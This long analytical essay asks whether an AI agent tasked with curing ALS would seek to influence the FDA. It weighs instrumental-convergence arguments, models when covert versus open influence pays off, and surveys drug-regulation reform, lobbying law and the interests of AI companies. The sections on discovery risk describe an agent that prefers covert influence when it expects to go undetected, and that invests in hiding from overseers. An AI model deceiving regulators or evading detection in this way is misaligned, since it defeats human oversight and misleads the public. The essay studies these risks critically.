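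In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more careful version of the idea. He describes each position an agent could be in by the gambles over final outcomes available there. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same gambles and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with unknown goals, choosing between the two, is more likely to pick the more powerful one. If that position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent picks it with probability 1.

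Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. A hospital that spends money on lobbying can't spend it on a trial. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every such choice and still predict what an unknown agent would do. A version of his proof with four possible outcomes shows why. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a one-in-three chance. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a one-in-six chance.

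- An agent that finds three outcomes excellent and one worthless prefers A. It can rule out the worthless one and be certain of an excellent result, whereas B would give it only five chances in six.
- An agent that values just one outcome prefers B, which gives it a half chance of that outcome instead of a third.

Neither position is more powerful in a sense that would predict both choices. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be little help in predicting what agents do in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things. The hospital's agent operates in that kind of world. Even if it captured the FDA, it would still have to deal with Congress, the courts and the European Medicines Agency.

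These are good objections to predicting what an agent will do without knowing its goal, but we know what the ALS agent has been told to do. Tarsney himself says that the trouble with ranking options arises when there is no substantive information about the agent's final goals. The case for expecting the agent to seek influence rests on influence being a good way to pursue this particular goal, not on a count of all possible goals. Whether it is a good way depends on how people word the goal and on what the agent would have to give up to gain influence.

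### Four ways to word the goal

"Cure ALS" is a vague instruction. The hospital could give its agent any of four more precise instructions, which differ in whether success depends on the regulator and in how long the agent would have a reason to care what the regulator does.

| Instruction | Does the regulator lie on the path to success? | When does the task end? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that works in cells | No | When a laboratory test shows the effect |
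| Prepare an application | Its rules do, but its verdict does not | When the file is complete |
| Win approval | Yes, its verdict is the success | When the FDA approves the drug |
| End the disease in the population | Yes, but approval is only one step | When nobody has the disease, which may be never |

An agent that only has to find a molecule resembles one of Gallow's examples, a superintelligent system whose sole goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. That system has no reason to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because doing so would delay the delivery. Lobbying regulators would likewise delay finding the molecule. Bostrom's worry about modest goals still applies, because the agent might keep testing its molecule forever to be sure it had succeeded. But this would give it a reason to seek laboratory time, not influence over the FDA.

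The FDA's rules determine what the application must contain. Shortening the list of requirements would reduce the agent's work, but it would usually take far longer than complying with them. The agent also has no motive to mislead reviewers, because its task ends before they read anything. This assumes that the trials are already complete. If the agent has to run them, the FDA can stop them with a clinical hold, so completing the task would depend on the regulator's decisions.

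An agent told to "win approval" has the most direct incentive to influence the FDA, because a useless drug counts as much as a good one if the FDA approves it. In the earlier worked example, each candidate had a one-in-ten chance of being effective, so influence brought patients no benefit on nine candidates out of ten, but an agent rewarded for approvals could gain from it on all ten. Once the FDA approves the drug, however, the agent has no further use for easier trial rules or a sympathetic agency, so a priority voucher would suit it better than a long campaign for reform.

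An agent told to end ALS has a reason to care about the FDA for decades, since people will go on developing the disease and every later drug will need approval too. But a useless drug does nothing for this goal, even if the FDA approves it, so the agent also has some reason to want a regulator that can recognise one. (How often approval and cure diverge in practice is a separate question.) *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The instructions to get a drug approved and to end ALS illustrate this need, because a lenient reviewer always promotes approval but promotes the end of ALS only if the drug works.

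A narrow instruction can therefore remove most of the agent's incentive to influence regulators, but it doesn't remove the hospital's. Someone there still wants the molecule to reach patients, and may well tell the agent to "win approval" next.

### The risk of discovery

In the earlier worked example, seeking influence was better than adding one more candidate if NqD was greater than H, where N is the number of candidates, q the chance of bringing approvals forward by D years, and H a drug's useful life in years. That example assumed the agent would face no penalty for trying. Suppose instead that there is a probability d that the attempt is discovered and the authorities shut down the whole programme, so that every effective drug loses all H years of its useful life.

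With p (a candidate's chance of being effective) and b (patients helped a year) as before, the expected gain from influence is

N p b (qD − dH).

One more candidate is still worth p b H. After cancelling p and b, influence is the better choice only if

N(qD − dH) > H.

This treats success and discovery as separate outcomes, and the remaining probability covers attempts that achieve nothing and that nobody notices. Clark estimates the value of influence in much the same way, as the chance of success times the gain, minus the resources spent trying, minus the chance of provoking the overseers times the extra harm they would then do to the goal. He thinks that when influence campaigns go wrong, they most often fail without being noticed.

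With the same values as before (H = 10, D = 1 and q = 0.5), influence brings each effective drug an expected gain of half a year and an expected loss of 10d years. With no risk of discovery, the agent needs more than 20 candidates for influence to be worthwhile. It needs more than 25 at a risk of 1 percent, more than 50 at 3 percent, and more than 100 at 4 percent. At 5 percent the gain and loss cancel out, so influence isn't worthwhile however many candidates there are.

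Without the risk, a bigger pipeline always made influence more attractive. Once the risk exceeds 5 percent, a bigger pipeline makes influence less attractive, because the agent has more to lose. If p is 0.1, b is 1,000 and the risk is 10 percent, an agent with 40 candidates can expect to lose 2,000 patient-years by attempting influence.

The 5 percent figure holds only if a shutdown destroys all of the drugs' value. If another company would take over the molecules after a two-year delay, each effective drug would lose two years instead of ten, and the break-even risk would rise to 25 percent. An agent that cares only about patients, and not about who treats them, should use the smaller loss, so it would be harder to deter than an agent that wanted its own programme to succeed.

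A public comment or a disclosed meeting with a senator carries almost none of this risk, because it is lawful and there is nothing to discover. Suppose that open influence succeeds with probability 0.3, covert influence succeeds with probability 0.5, and they cost the same. Per effective drug, the covert route gains 0.2 years but loses 10d years, where d is the probability of discovery, so open influence is better once d exceeds 2 percent. If both routes are equally likely to work, any risk of discovery makes the open one better. In this model, open, lawful influence is therefore better than covert influence unless secrecy makes success much more likely or discovery is very unlikely. The agent still has a reason to try to influence the FDA once it has more than 33 candidates, because open influence with a 0.3 chance of success is then better than adding another candidate.

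Open influence can also be misleading. The agent might sign its comment and file it on time but omit the results from mice that got worse. Clark distinguishes earning an overseer's trust from capturing the overseer by asking whether the agent's strategy would work just as well if the overseer had an accurate picture of the agent's conduct. If it would, the agent is relying on trust rather than benefiting from a false picture. The formula can't distinguish trust from capture because d measures only the risk of a shutdown.

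### An agent that expects to get away with it

If the agent believes nobody will ever discover what it does, d is zero, the threshold returns to 20 candidates, and the agent no longer prefers openness. With 40 candidates and the same chances of success, covert influence is worth 2,000 patient-years and open influence is worth 1,200. Harsher penalties wouldn't change these values, since the agent would multiply the penalties by zero.

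The agent acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If an agent with 40 candidates believes the risk is 1 percent when it is actually 6 percent, it will go ahead and lose an expected 400 patient-years. The threat of a shutdown also gives the agent a reason to become better at hiding. For an agent with 100 candidates that is already using covert influence, cutting the risk of discovery by one percentage point is worth 1,000 patient-years, as much as another candidate. Clark makes a related point about overseers who rely on deterrence, that an agent can try to change the things that deter it.

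Gallow's objection is therefore much weaker in this case, because it depends on costs and risks, and the agent expects few of either. Thorstad's objection still stands, because his example was a bank he could rob without being caught. Tarsney also allows that some agents may be averse to seeking power and might not seek it even when doing so would best serve their goals.

How well such an aversion prevents deception depends on its form. Suppose that the agent treats deceiving the FDA as being as bad as losing 10,000 patient-years. Each candidate in its pipeline adds 50 patient-years to the value of covert influence, so with no risk of discovery, the aversion raises the number of candidates at which covert influence becomes worthwhile from 20 to 220. An agent with a larger pipeline would still favor deception. A rule that removes deception from the agent's options works for a pipeline of any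 size. Thorstad includes such rules among the remedies open to designers, but his own scruples sound less absolute. He writes that he is willing to bend them from time to time, but not to toss them aside even for great gain.

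## The case that changing the approval rules is a proper part of curing disease

A rule against deception would still allow the ALS agent to argue, openly and in the hospital's name, that the FDA asks for the wrong trials. Some people would want it to. If a needless requirement keeps a working drug from patients, removing the requirement helps cure the disease, much as finding the drug did.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has defended a version of this view in two essays. He writes about what societies should do with powerful AI, but a single agent could use the same reasons just as well to justify its own actions.

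### Ways around the bureaucracy

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He assumed that the AI would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to direct laboratory work. He thought it would still be slowed by the fixed speed at which cells grow, frequent gaps in data, and "constraints from humans", including the legal requirements on clinical trials.

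Amodei writes that an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals people would want it to have, would not want to break laws or harm anyone. But he thinks that over a longer period AI might find ways around human constraints "within ethical limits". It could help improve the trial system, help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or improve the science until human trials become cheaper or less necessary.

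Improving the science doesn't require a regulator's consent and isn't regulatory influence, but improving the trial system means changing the rules. Creating a new jurisdiction goes further, because it would let drug developers choose their regulator. The FDA could still reject data from that jurisdiction, but it might find that harder if patients elsewhere were already taking the drug.

Amodei expects intelligence to increasingly "route around" whatever limits it. Omohundro used much the same image in 2008 as a warning. Ethical limits separate the outcome Amodei hopes for from the one Omohundro warned about, so much depends on what those limits are and whether the system really has them.

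But Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, not mainly because of regulators. The average cancer drug has serious side effects and adds a few months of life, a benefit so small that measuring it takes a huge study. Drugs with large effects get through faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. Amodei thinks two months would have been about right, but he considers delays of around a year per drug compatible with his forecast. An agent that accepted this account would spend most of its money looking for a drug with a large effect.

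### "Jam or overload"

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asks for stricter regulation of AI itself, with mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. But in fields that AI speeds up, such as medicine, he worries more that regulators will hold back progress than that they will miss risks. He expects AI to send them many more drug candidates, with larger effects and fewer side effects, including new kinds of therapy and treatments for diseases that have none today. A candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because the system is designed on the assumption that most candidates don't work or aren't safe. He writes that without reform, AI will "jam or overload this system".

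Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the FDA can review 60 applications a year and AI raises the number arriving from 60 to 90. The backlog grows by 30 a year, so after four years it stands at 120 and a new application waits two years before its review begins. The FDA could stop the backlog growing by hiring 50% more reviewers or by doing a third less work on each application. Only the second option reduces scrutiny, so the risk of a backlog is as good an argument for a bigger FDA as for a more lenient one.

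Amodei mostly proposes something else, which is to cut the number of slow experiments that developers must run. He wants agencies to decide now what it would take for them to accept AI simulation or analysis instead, so that they can adopt the new methods as soon as these work. He lists six areas:

- modelling how a drug moves through the body and what it does there (pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics)
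- predicting toxicity, to avoid tests in several animal species
- choosing doses more accurately, so that trials don't have to cover a wide range
- validating biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or of a drug's effect, by analysing large datasets
- synthetic control arms, which use existing or simulated data in place of some of the patients who would otherwise go untreated for comparison
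- developing surrogate endpoints, particularly for ageing and for diseases that destroy nerve cells.

He also asks for "more radical and flexible mechanisms for accelerated approval". Under the FDA's current accelerated approval rules, a drug can go on sale because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint, and the company proves the benefit to patients afterwards. Amodei expects some treatments to work very well "out of the blue" and doesn't want regulators to be excessively sceptical of them. He would also like democracies to harmonise their approval systems, which would help an agent that otherwise faces dozens of regulators. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) summarised his proposals as faster approval for drugs discovered by AI, but most of them concern testing methods that a developer could use on any drug.

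Amodei says that he doesn't want "snake-oil drugs or widespread safety incidents", and some of his six areas are more likely to lead to these than others. If a model wrongly predicted that the ALS molecule was harmless, the error would probably come to light when the molecule harmed the first volunteers. A bad surrogate endpoint is harder to catch. The molecule might improve a blood marker without slowing the paralysis, and the FDA would approve it before anyone knew. Synthetic control arms would spare some ALS patients a placebo, but because the disease advances at very different speeds in different patients, a small mismatch between the real patients and the synthetic ones could look like a drug effect.

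It is hard to object to agencies working out in advance what evidence they would need before trusting a new method. But the more radical forms of accelerated approval depend on AI producing the outstanding drugs that Amodei expects. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (April 2026) noted that no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had yet passed a phase 3 trial. It also cited a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, which found that AI-discovered drugs failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs.

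Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that Amodei, in an interview, conflated a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better molecule improves the chance of success, but recruiting patients and following them still takes time. The article adds that AI needs rich human data, especially from small early studies, before it can design good drug candidates. If that is right, an agent trying to cure a disease should want rules that make early trials easier to run, and should be wary of replacing those trials with simulations.

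### OpenAI's different list

*Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures*, OpenAI's April 2026 set of proposals, leaves approval standards almost entirely alone. It puts the path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years, and only 7.9 percent of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval. Average trial time rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018, while the FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. OpenAI concludes that trials are the bottleneck, although the FDA's requirements help determine how long they take.

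OpenAI's requests follow from that view of the problem. It wants medical and scientific data to be easier for AI to read, with privacy protections, and it wants universities and national laboratories to have lasting access to advanced AI. It also asks for more laboratories, computing power and trial capacity, and for training for scientists. A hospital persuaded by this would still have something to lobby for. Its agent might write to Congress about data sharing and trial sites without asking the FDA to accept weaker evidence.

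### What the companies stand to gain

Both companies would profit from some of the changes they recommend. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for drug research a day after Axios described the company's report as functioning as a "policy pitch". The model's published prices took effect in October. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI has also agreed to buy Orchestra Bio, which sells AI agents that track drug programmes and work out which trial dates will slip when a manufacturing batch fails.

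Anthropic has gone further and become a drug developer. In April 2026 it reportedly paid $400 million in stock for a biotech start-up, according to Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*. It then announced its own early-stage research on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said it is doing this because the work fits its mission and because first-hand experience will help it build better tools for the industry.

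In July, the month after Amodei's second essay, Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, whose founder, Cody Tranbarger, was its only full-time employee. Tranbarger had used Claude to coordinate contracts, logistics and experiments across 11 outside laboratories, a role close to that of the imaginary ALS agent. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) describes antibodies for two rare muscular dystrophies. Seven treated mice had almost twice the grip strength of four untreated ones, but the researchers hadn't assigned the treatment at random, and they tested the two groups months apart. Of the six mistakes by Claude that the team reviewed, at least three reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent.

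These are now the first programmes in Anthropic's own pipeline, and a drug could be ready for human trials as soon as late 2028, according to NDTV's *A One-Person Startup Just Got Bought By Anthropic*. From then on the company would need the FDA's permission like any other sponsor.

Anthropic has also appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis, to its board. He used to chair the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the industry's main lobby group, and is still on its board. Amodei thanks him for commenting on drafts of the June essay. According to MedCity News (2026), Narasimhan has estimated that AI platforms such as Anthropic's Claude Science could help cut a drug's path to approval from about 12 years to seven or eight and double the industry's success rate to 16 percent. But Chris Boerner, who runs Bristol Myers Squibb, one of Anthropic's partners, has warned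 against overselling what AI can do soon.

Anthropic spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $720,000 in 2024, according to its disclosure filings. The company also lobbies on AI regulation and chip exports, and the filings don't break down the spending by subject, so nobody can tell from them how much, if any, went to lobbying on drugs. In the June essay, Amodei promises substantial financial backing for proposals on AI testing and job losses, but not for FDA reform.

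A critic can easily call this argument self-interested, since a company that sells AI predictions, and now owns drug candidates, wants the regulator to accept AI predictions as evidence. Amodei raised the general problem in 2024, writing that AI companies can come off as propagandists when they praise the technology's benefits, and that too much "talking your book" is bad for the soul.

Amodei's defenders can reply that a proposal isn't wrong because its author would gain from it. He published his requests openly and named the Novartis executive who read them. He also asks for a government power to block his own company's main product, which suggests he doesn't simply dislike regulators. A reader of Stigler might answer that costly testing could also keep out smaller rivals. The charge of self-interest is strongest where the proposals call for judgement. Somebody has to decide how accurate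 a toxicity prediction must be before it can replace an animal test, and a company that sells the predictions gains from a low standard even if it sincerely believes the standard is high enough.

### An agent that is simply told to lobby

If an agent's owner already wants to influence regulators, it matters less whether the agent would discover the value of influence for itself. A drug company that thinks the rules are too strict can tell its agent to draft comments, find sympathetic members of Congress and prepare the chief executive for a meeting with the FDA commissioner. The agent can do all of this just by following instructions, without any drive towards power.

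Owners may also have a stronger reason to seek influence than any single agent would. In the earlier worked example, influence was the better investment only above 20 drug candidates, and the hospital has one. Anthropic has two muscular dystrophy programmes from Mithril, but it also gains when a customer's programme moves faster and the customer buys more of its services. The threshold of 20 doesn't carry over exactly, because Anthropic gains revenue as well as healthier patients, but influence would benefit far more drugs than those in its own pipeline.

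An instruction to lobby helps anyone supervising the agent, because there is a record of the instruction and who gave it. But instructions are often loose. If a hospital tells its agent to "do what you can to speed up the review", the agent still has to choose the means, and it might choose improper ones. A public comment and a misleading summary of side effects could both speed up the review.

### Where legitimate influence ends

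John Nay, a researcher at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, tested an early AI lobbyist in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023). He gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the summary of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its business, and asked whether the bill was relevant to the company, with an explanation and a confidence level. If the answer was yes, the model drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes that would suit the company. One sample letter was for Alkermes, a drug maker, about a bill on Medicare drug prices.

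The model judged relevance correctly about 75 percent of the time, only a little better than the 71 percent it would have scored by answering "not relevant" every time. A slightly older model scored only 52 percent, so the technology was improving quickly. Nay didn't test whether the letters would persuade anyone. He expected firms to use less and less human oversight of what AI wrote to Congress and agencies, and he asked where to draw the line between human-driven and AI-driven influence on policy.

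Drafting is no longer much of an obstacle. At Enveda, another of Anthropic's partners, Claude took four hours to draft a regulatory document that normally takes about three months, according to NDTV. The document was part of an ordinary drug programme, not lobbying, but writing a good letter to a senator about trial rules requires similar skills.

American disclosure law was written for human lobbyists. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an "individual" who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. An AI system almost certainly does not count as an individual. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that "individual" in the patent statute means a human being.

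If a hospital employee sends the senator a letter that the agent wrote, the employee has made the contact. But the agent may have done nearly all the research and drafting, which would have counted towards the employee's 20 percent if the employee had done it. A hospital could therefore run a busy campaign without employing anyone who meets the definition of a lobbyist, and it wouldn't have to register. The Act also covers only contacts with certain officials, including the FDA commissioner and members of Congress but generally not the career scientists who review applications.

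The Act does not cover public comments that an agency has requested in the Federal Register, largely because anyone can read them. In April 2026, according to the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, the FDA requested comments on a pilot that would use AI in early trials, and dose selection was one of the topics. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Do*, a law firm's note to clients, described the comment period as "a 30-day window to influence the regulatory framework before it is set". Commenting is one of the most legitimate ways for an agent seeking a cure to influence the FDA, because the agency invited comments and opponents can read and answer them.

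OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. The new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and its other values include honesty and human agency. In the 2025 version, which covered agents in more detail, OpenAI told models not to pursue resources as an end in themselves and asked for an agreed scope of action, which could specify the sub-goals an agent may pursue. By that standard, a hospital can authorise a lobbying campaign by asking for one, but arguably not by saying only "cure ALS".

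Anthropic addresses institutions more directly in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It tells Claude not to seek power in unauthorised ways and not to help others concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether the power remains subject to checks, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic accepts that people often seek advantage legitimately in ordinary political life. It also says that, apart from considering the harm its conduct could do to the company, Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when advising or helping people. If Claude followed that rule, it would assess Amodei's proposals for the FDA as it would anyone else's.

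Under these rules, Claude should refuse to help bribe a reviewer and may help write a comment. A harder case is one in which the ALS agent writes 400 different comments on a draft guidance document, and 400 patients read, agree with and sign them. Each comment is accurate, each signature is real, and no disclosure law requires anyone to mention the agent. The FDA would still think that 400 people had each worked out what to say, when one system had composed every argument. Clark's test for telling trust from capture is whether the strategy would work as well if the overseer had an accurate picture. This suggests that the campaign is persuasion if the agent would lose nothing by adding a line to each comment saying who drafted it, but relies on the FDA's mistake if the agent has a reason to leave that line out.

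## How much of the wait for a cure is due to the regulator

Organising 400 letters to the FDA is worthwhile only if the FDA's rules add a lot to ALS patients' wait for a cure. Many people who develop medicines think the main obstacles are elsewhere. If they are right, an agent could win every concession it asked for and patients would still wait almost as long.

### Biology, data and money

Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Her *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) responds to the promise that superintelligent AI will cure cancer, and argues that a lack of intelligence isn't what holds cures back. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and only 73 days by 2020, yet the number of drugs the FDA approves has stayed flat for decades.

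Researchers have to measure what happens in bodies because biology, unlike chess, has no complete set of rules from which a computer could work out the answer. Much of the existing data is poor. Javorsky writes that up to 70 percent of biomedical findings fail to replicate, and that an AI system trained on them would learn the errors too. She also writes that 97 percent of cures in mice fail in people.

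Some drugs work but still don't reach patients. Researchers used AI to find an antibiotic called halicin and validated it in 2020, but patients still can't get it. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that companies see little reason to pay to take a new antibiotic through the FDA, because people take antibiotics briefly and doctors hold new ones in reserve.

Drug company executives mostly agree with her about biology. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said his company had used about 50 AI firms to search its data on 10,000 compounds and none had produced a working drug, according to Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*. Vas Narasimhan, Novartis chief executive and Anthropic board member, told the Financial Times in November that researchers understand only about 5 percent of what happens in the human body, according to *מנכ"ל ענקית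 התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*, ynet's Hebrew account of the interview. The failure rates support the executives' view, though they have some reason to play down AI because their companies depend on human expertise.

Narasimhan says 8 percent of drugs that enter human trials succeed, and he hopes AI will raise that to 12 percent within a decade. (Earlier in the year he had spoken of 16 percent.) Suppose a laboratory tests its candidates one at a time and each failure takes three years, an invented figure. At 8 percent, the laboratory should expect 11.5 failures before its first success, or 34.5 years. At 12 percent, it should expect 7.3 failures, or 22 years, so better science would save 12.5 years. If the success rate stayed at 8 percent and easier rules cut six months from each failed attempt, the saving would be less than six years. Real developers test many candidates at once, which makes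 both savings smaller.

So an agent with money to spend has a strong reason to put most of it into understanding the disease. But the regulator could still matter. Javorsky shows that drug approvals have stayed flat as knowledge has grown, which overly strict rules could explain as easily as difficult biology. Her summary of the essay calls the great medical problems "data-limited, regulation-limited, and incentive-limited", and her list of ten obstacles includes an outdated FDA. She objects that the agency still relies on a framework from 1962, designed for one drug, one disease and one average result. A drug that works remarkably well in 30 percent of patients can fail under that framework.

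The rules also affect the incentive to invest in research. Ruxandra Teslo, writing in Asimov Press, cites a 2015 study of cancer research. About 92 percent of approvals in blood cancers rested on surrogate endpoints, which give quick answers, compared with only about half in solid tumours. Private investment was 112 percent higher in blood cancers. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises research spending by 7 to 23 percent. An agent that shortened trials might therefore lead other people to look for cures as well.

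### Where twelve years go

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in April 2026 that a promising medicine typically takes 10 to 12 years to reach patients. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA unveils plan for real-time review of clinical trial data*, he added that 45 percent of the time from the start of phase 1 to the application for approval is "dead time", in which staff do paperwork instead of running the trial. OpenAI's policy proposals put average trial time at 89.8 months and the FDA's final review at 9.9 months. These figures give a rough breakdown of a 12-year total.

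| Stage | Years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 3.7 | 31% |
| Running the trials | 4.1 | 34% |
| Paperwork and gaps during the trial years | 3.4 | 28% |
| Final FDA review | 0.8 | 7% |

The laboratory figure is the total minus the other three figures, and it is close to the four years Narasimhan gives for discovery. If the total is ten years instead, the laboratory figure falls to less than two years and the others stay the same. The third row is the least certain, because Makary gave his percentage to reporters without a breakdown and the trial times date from 2014–2018.

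The third row includes the time it takes for trial data to reach the FDA. Hospitals send their results to the sponsor, which analyses them and later submits its findings to the FDA. This takes months or even years, according to RTTNews' *FDA Moves To Modernize Drug Development With Real-Time Clinical Trials* (2026). The row also includes work that has little to do with the FDA, such as negotiating contracts with each hospital.

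Most people who complain that the FDA is slow are thinking of final review, which is the shortest stage. It has become about 1.4 years shorter since 1992. Even if the FDA approved every drug on the day the application arrived, patients would get new drugs only ten months sooner than they do now.

### Time that biology takes and time that rules take

Narasimhan divides the delays differently, into information latency, operational latency and biological latency, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. Information latency is roughly the time spent waiting for answers, and operational latency is roughly the time spent getting things done. Together they make up about 40 percent of development, or 4.8 years out of 12, and he thinks new tools could cut them sharply. He expects little change in biological latency, which is the time that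 cell models, animal tests and human trials need. If AI eliminated the first two kinds, development would still take 7.2 years.

He has no separate category for the regulator because its demands fall under all three of his categories. Filling in a form for the FDA is an operational delay. Following patients for four years counts as a biological delay, even though someone decided that four years of results were necessary.

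Teslo explains that a new drug for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, has to reduce fractures. Fractures are fairly rare even among people at high risk, so a phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Tests in rats predict the results in people so well that 83.7 percent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58 percent across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development, mainly because the trials are so expensive.

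Regulators can't make fractures happen sooner, but bone density changes before a bone breaks, so a trial that measured density could be smaller and shorter. Getting regulators to accept density as a surrogate endpoint took 12 years. Teslo blames the delay on data scattered among many companies, too little funding for work that benefits every competitor, and a slow and opaque regulatory process. The three to five years are therefore partly biological, and only the part that comes from the choice of outcome can be influenced.

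An agent could save more time by changing the trial rules than by hurrying a decision. The FDA takes ten months to judge an application, but the sponsor has spent the previous seven and a half years producing the evidence it expects the FDA to want. A faster decision can save only some of the ten months, while a change in what the FDA accepts as evidence can shorten the earlier years for every later drug of the same kind. Narasimhan said in November that development would speed up dramatically only if regulators asked for fewer trials because they were convinced that developers could predict a drug's behaviour in the body with high certainty. He doesn't expect animal and human testing to become unnecessary in the foreseeable future.

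Drug sponsors have already won some reduction in the evidence needed for approval. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. The number of studies per approval fell steadily, and since 2017 the most common number has been one. So when the FDA announced in February that a single pivotal trial would be the norm, it was partly confirming existing practice. Dropping a second trial may also save more money than time, since a company can run two trials at once.

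### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines won approval in nine months, and people who think medicine could move much faster often cite them. Javorsky gives two reasons why other diseases can't match that. Someone who catches Covid-19 shows symptoms within about 7 to 10 days, so a trial soon shows whether vaccinated people fall ill less often. Most trials in cancer or Alzheimer's disease need to follow people for five or six years. The nine months also exclude more than a decade of earlier work on mRNA technology, including safety tests and regulatory submissions.

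Both points are right, and they are reasons not to expect a cure for ALS in nine months. But the vaccines went through large trials and a regulator's review in less time than paperwork and gaps add to an ordinary drug's development. Much of that delay must therefore be avoidable when governments, companies and hospitals all hurry. It is less clear that one agent could get them to hurry for a disease that threatens far fewer people.

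### What reforms are expected to save

In April 2026 the FDA began testing real-time trials, in which its reviewers see safety signals and agreed measures of effectiveness through a cloud system while the trial is running. AstraZeneca is using the system in a phase 2 lymphoma trial and Amgen in an early trial for lung cancer. If a tumour shrinks, reviewers can find out as the radiologist reads the scan. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, hopes a drug could then move from phase 1 to phase 2 without the FDA having to reanalyse all the data.

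Real-time trials are meant to shorten the 3.4 years of paperwork and gaps, but the FDA hasn't said by how much. For now it is also collecting the data in the usual way, so the first companies to take part still have their normal paperwork. Fred Ledley, a former biotech executive now at Bentley University, told Fierce Biotech he was glad the FDA had started with a pilot, because speed and the quality of review can conflict.

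Operation TrialBlazer, which the Department of Health and Human Services (which includes the FDA) announced on 22 June 2026, is broader. The department estimates that the initiative could halve the time clinical trials take, according to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program*. That looks optimistic, because half of seven and a half years is more than all of Makary's dead time, so the trials themselves would have to become shorter too. The initiative does include the FDA's revised draft guidance on evidence of effectiveness, which might shorten some trials.

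The FDA's estimate for the earliest stage is smaller, at 6 to 12 months, and some of that saving requires no change in the rules. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) explains that some companies had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first human trial requires, and that submitting only what is necessary can save that much time. An agent could get this benefit by checking what the FDA requires and submitting only that.

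The best-known part of TrialBlazer is the pilot for first human trials that the FDA opened in September. The agency says a first human trial can take up to two years to complete in the United States. According to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*, it plans to choose only eight to ten pairs, by 18 December, so there are no results yet.

Two former FDA officials doubt that the agency is the main cause of delays in early trials. BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out* quotes Harpreet Singh, who directed one of the FDA's oncology divisions, as saying the agency is "not the primary source of most delays." She blamed the time hospitals take to open a trial, their costs and their ethics boards. Hilary Marston, formerly the FDA's chief medical officer, agreed that little would improve until someone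 dealt with the hospitals.

When a trial runs at several hospitals, each one's ethics board may ask for its own changes to the plan. Dave Penake, who runs Saol Therapeutics, thought a central board could save 6 to 12 months. In 2022 the FDA proposed requiring a single board for most such trials, and four years later it is still considering how to do this. Hospitals may resist because they don't usually like to give up oversight of research on their own premises. The ALS agent works for a research hospital, so it could start by asking its employer to accept another board's review.

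Companies cause delays too. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the AI trial company QuantHealth, says in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) that sponsors often fall short on trial design. If the hospital's ALS trial is too small to detect a real effect, a quicker review only means the trial fails sooner.

### Going to Australia instead

Australia has lighter rules for early trials. In most cases an ethics committee approves the trial and the sponsor notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. Teslo reports that patients there get their first dose about twice as fast as in the United States, though her source is informal interviews with industry leaders. Penake said that before the first human dose, the United States also requires a lot of laboratory and animal data that some other countries don't ask for until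 phase 2.

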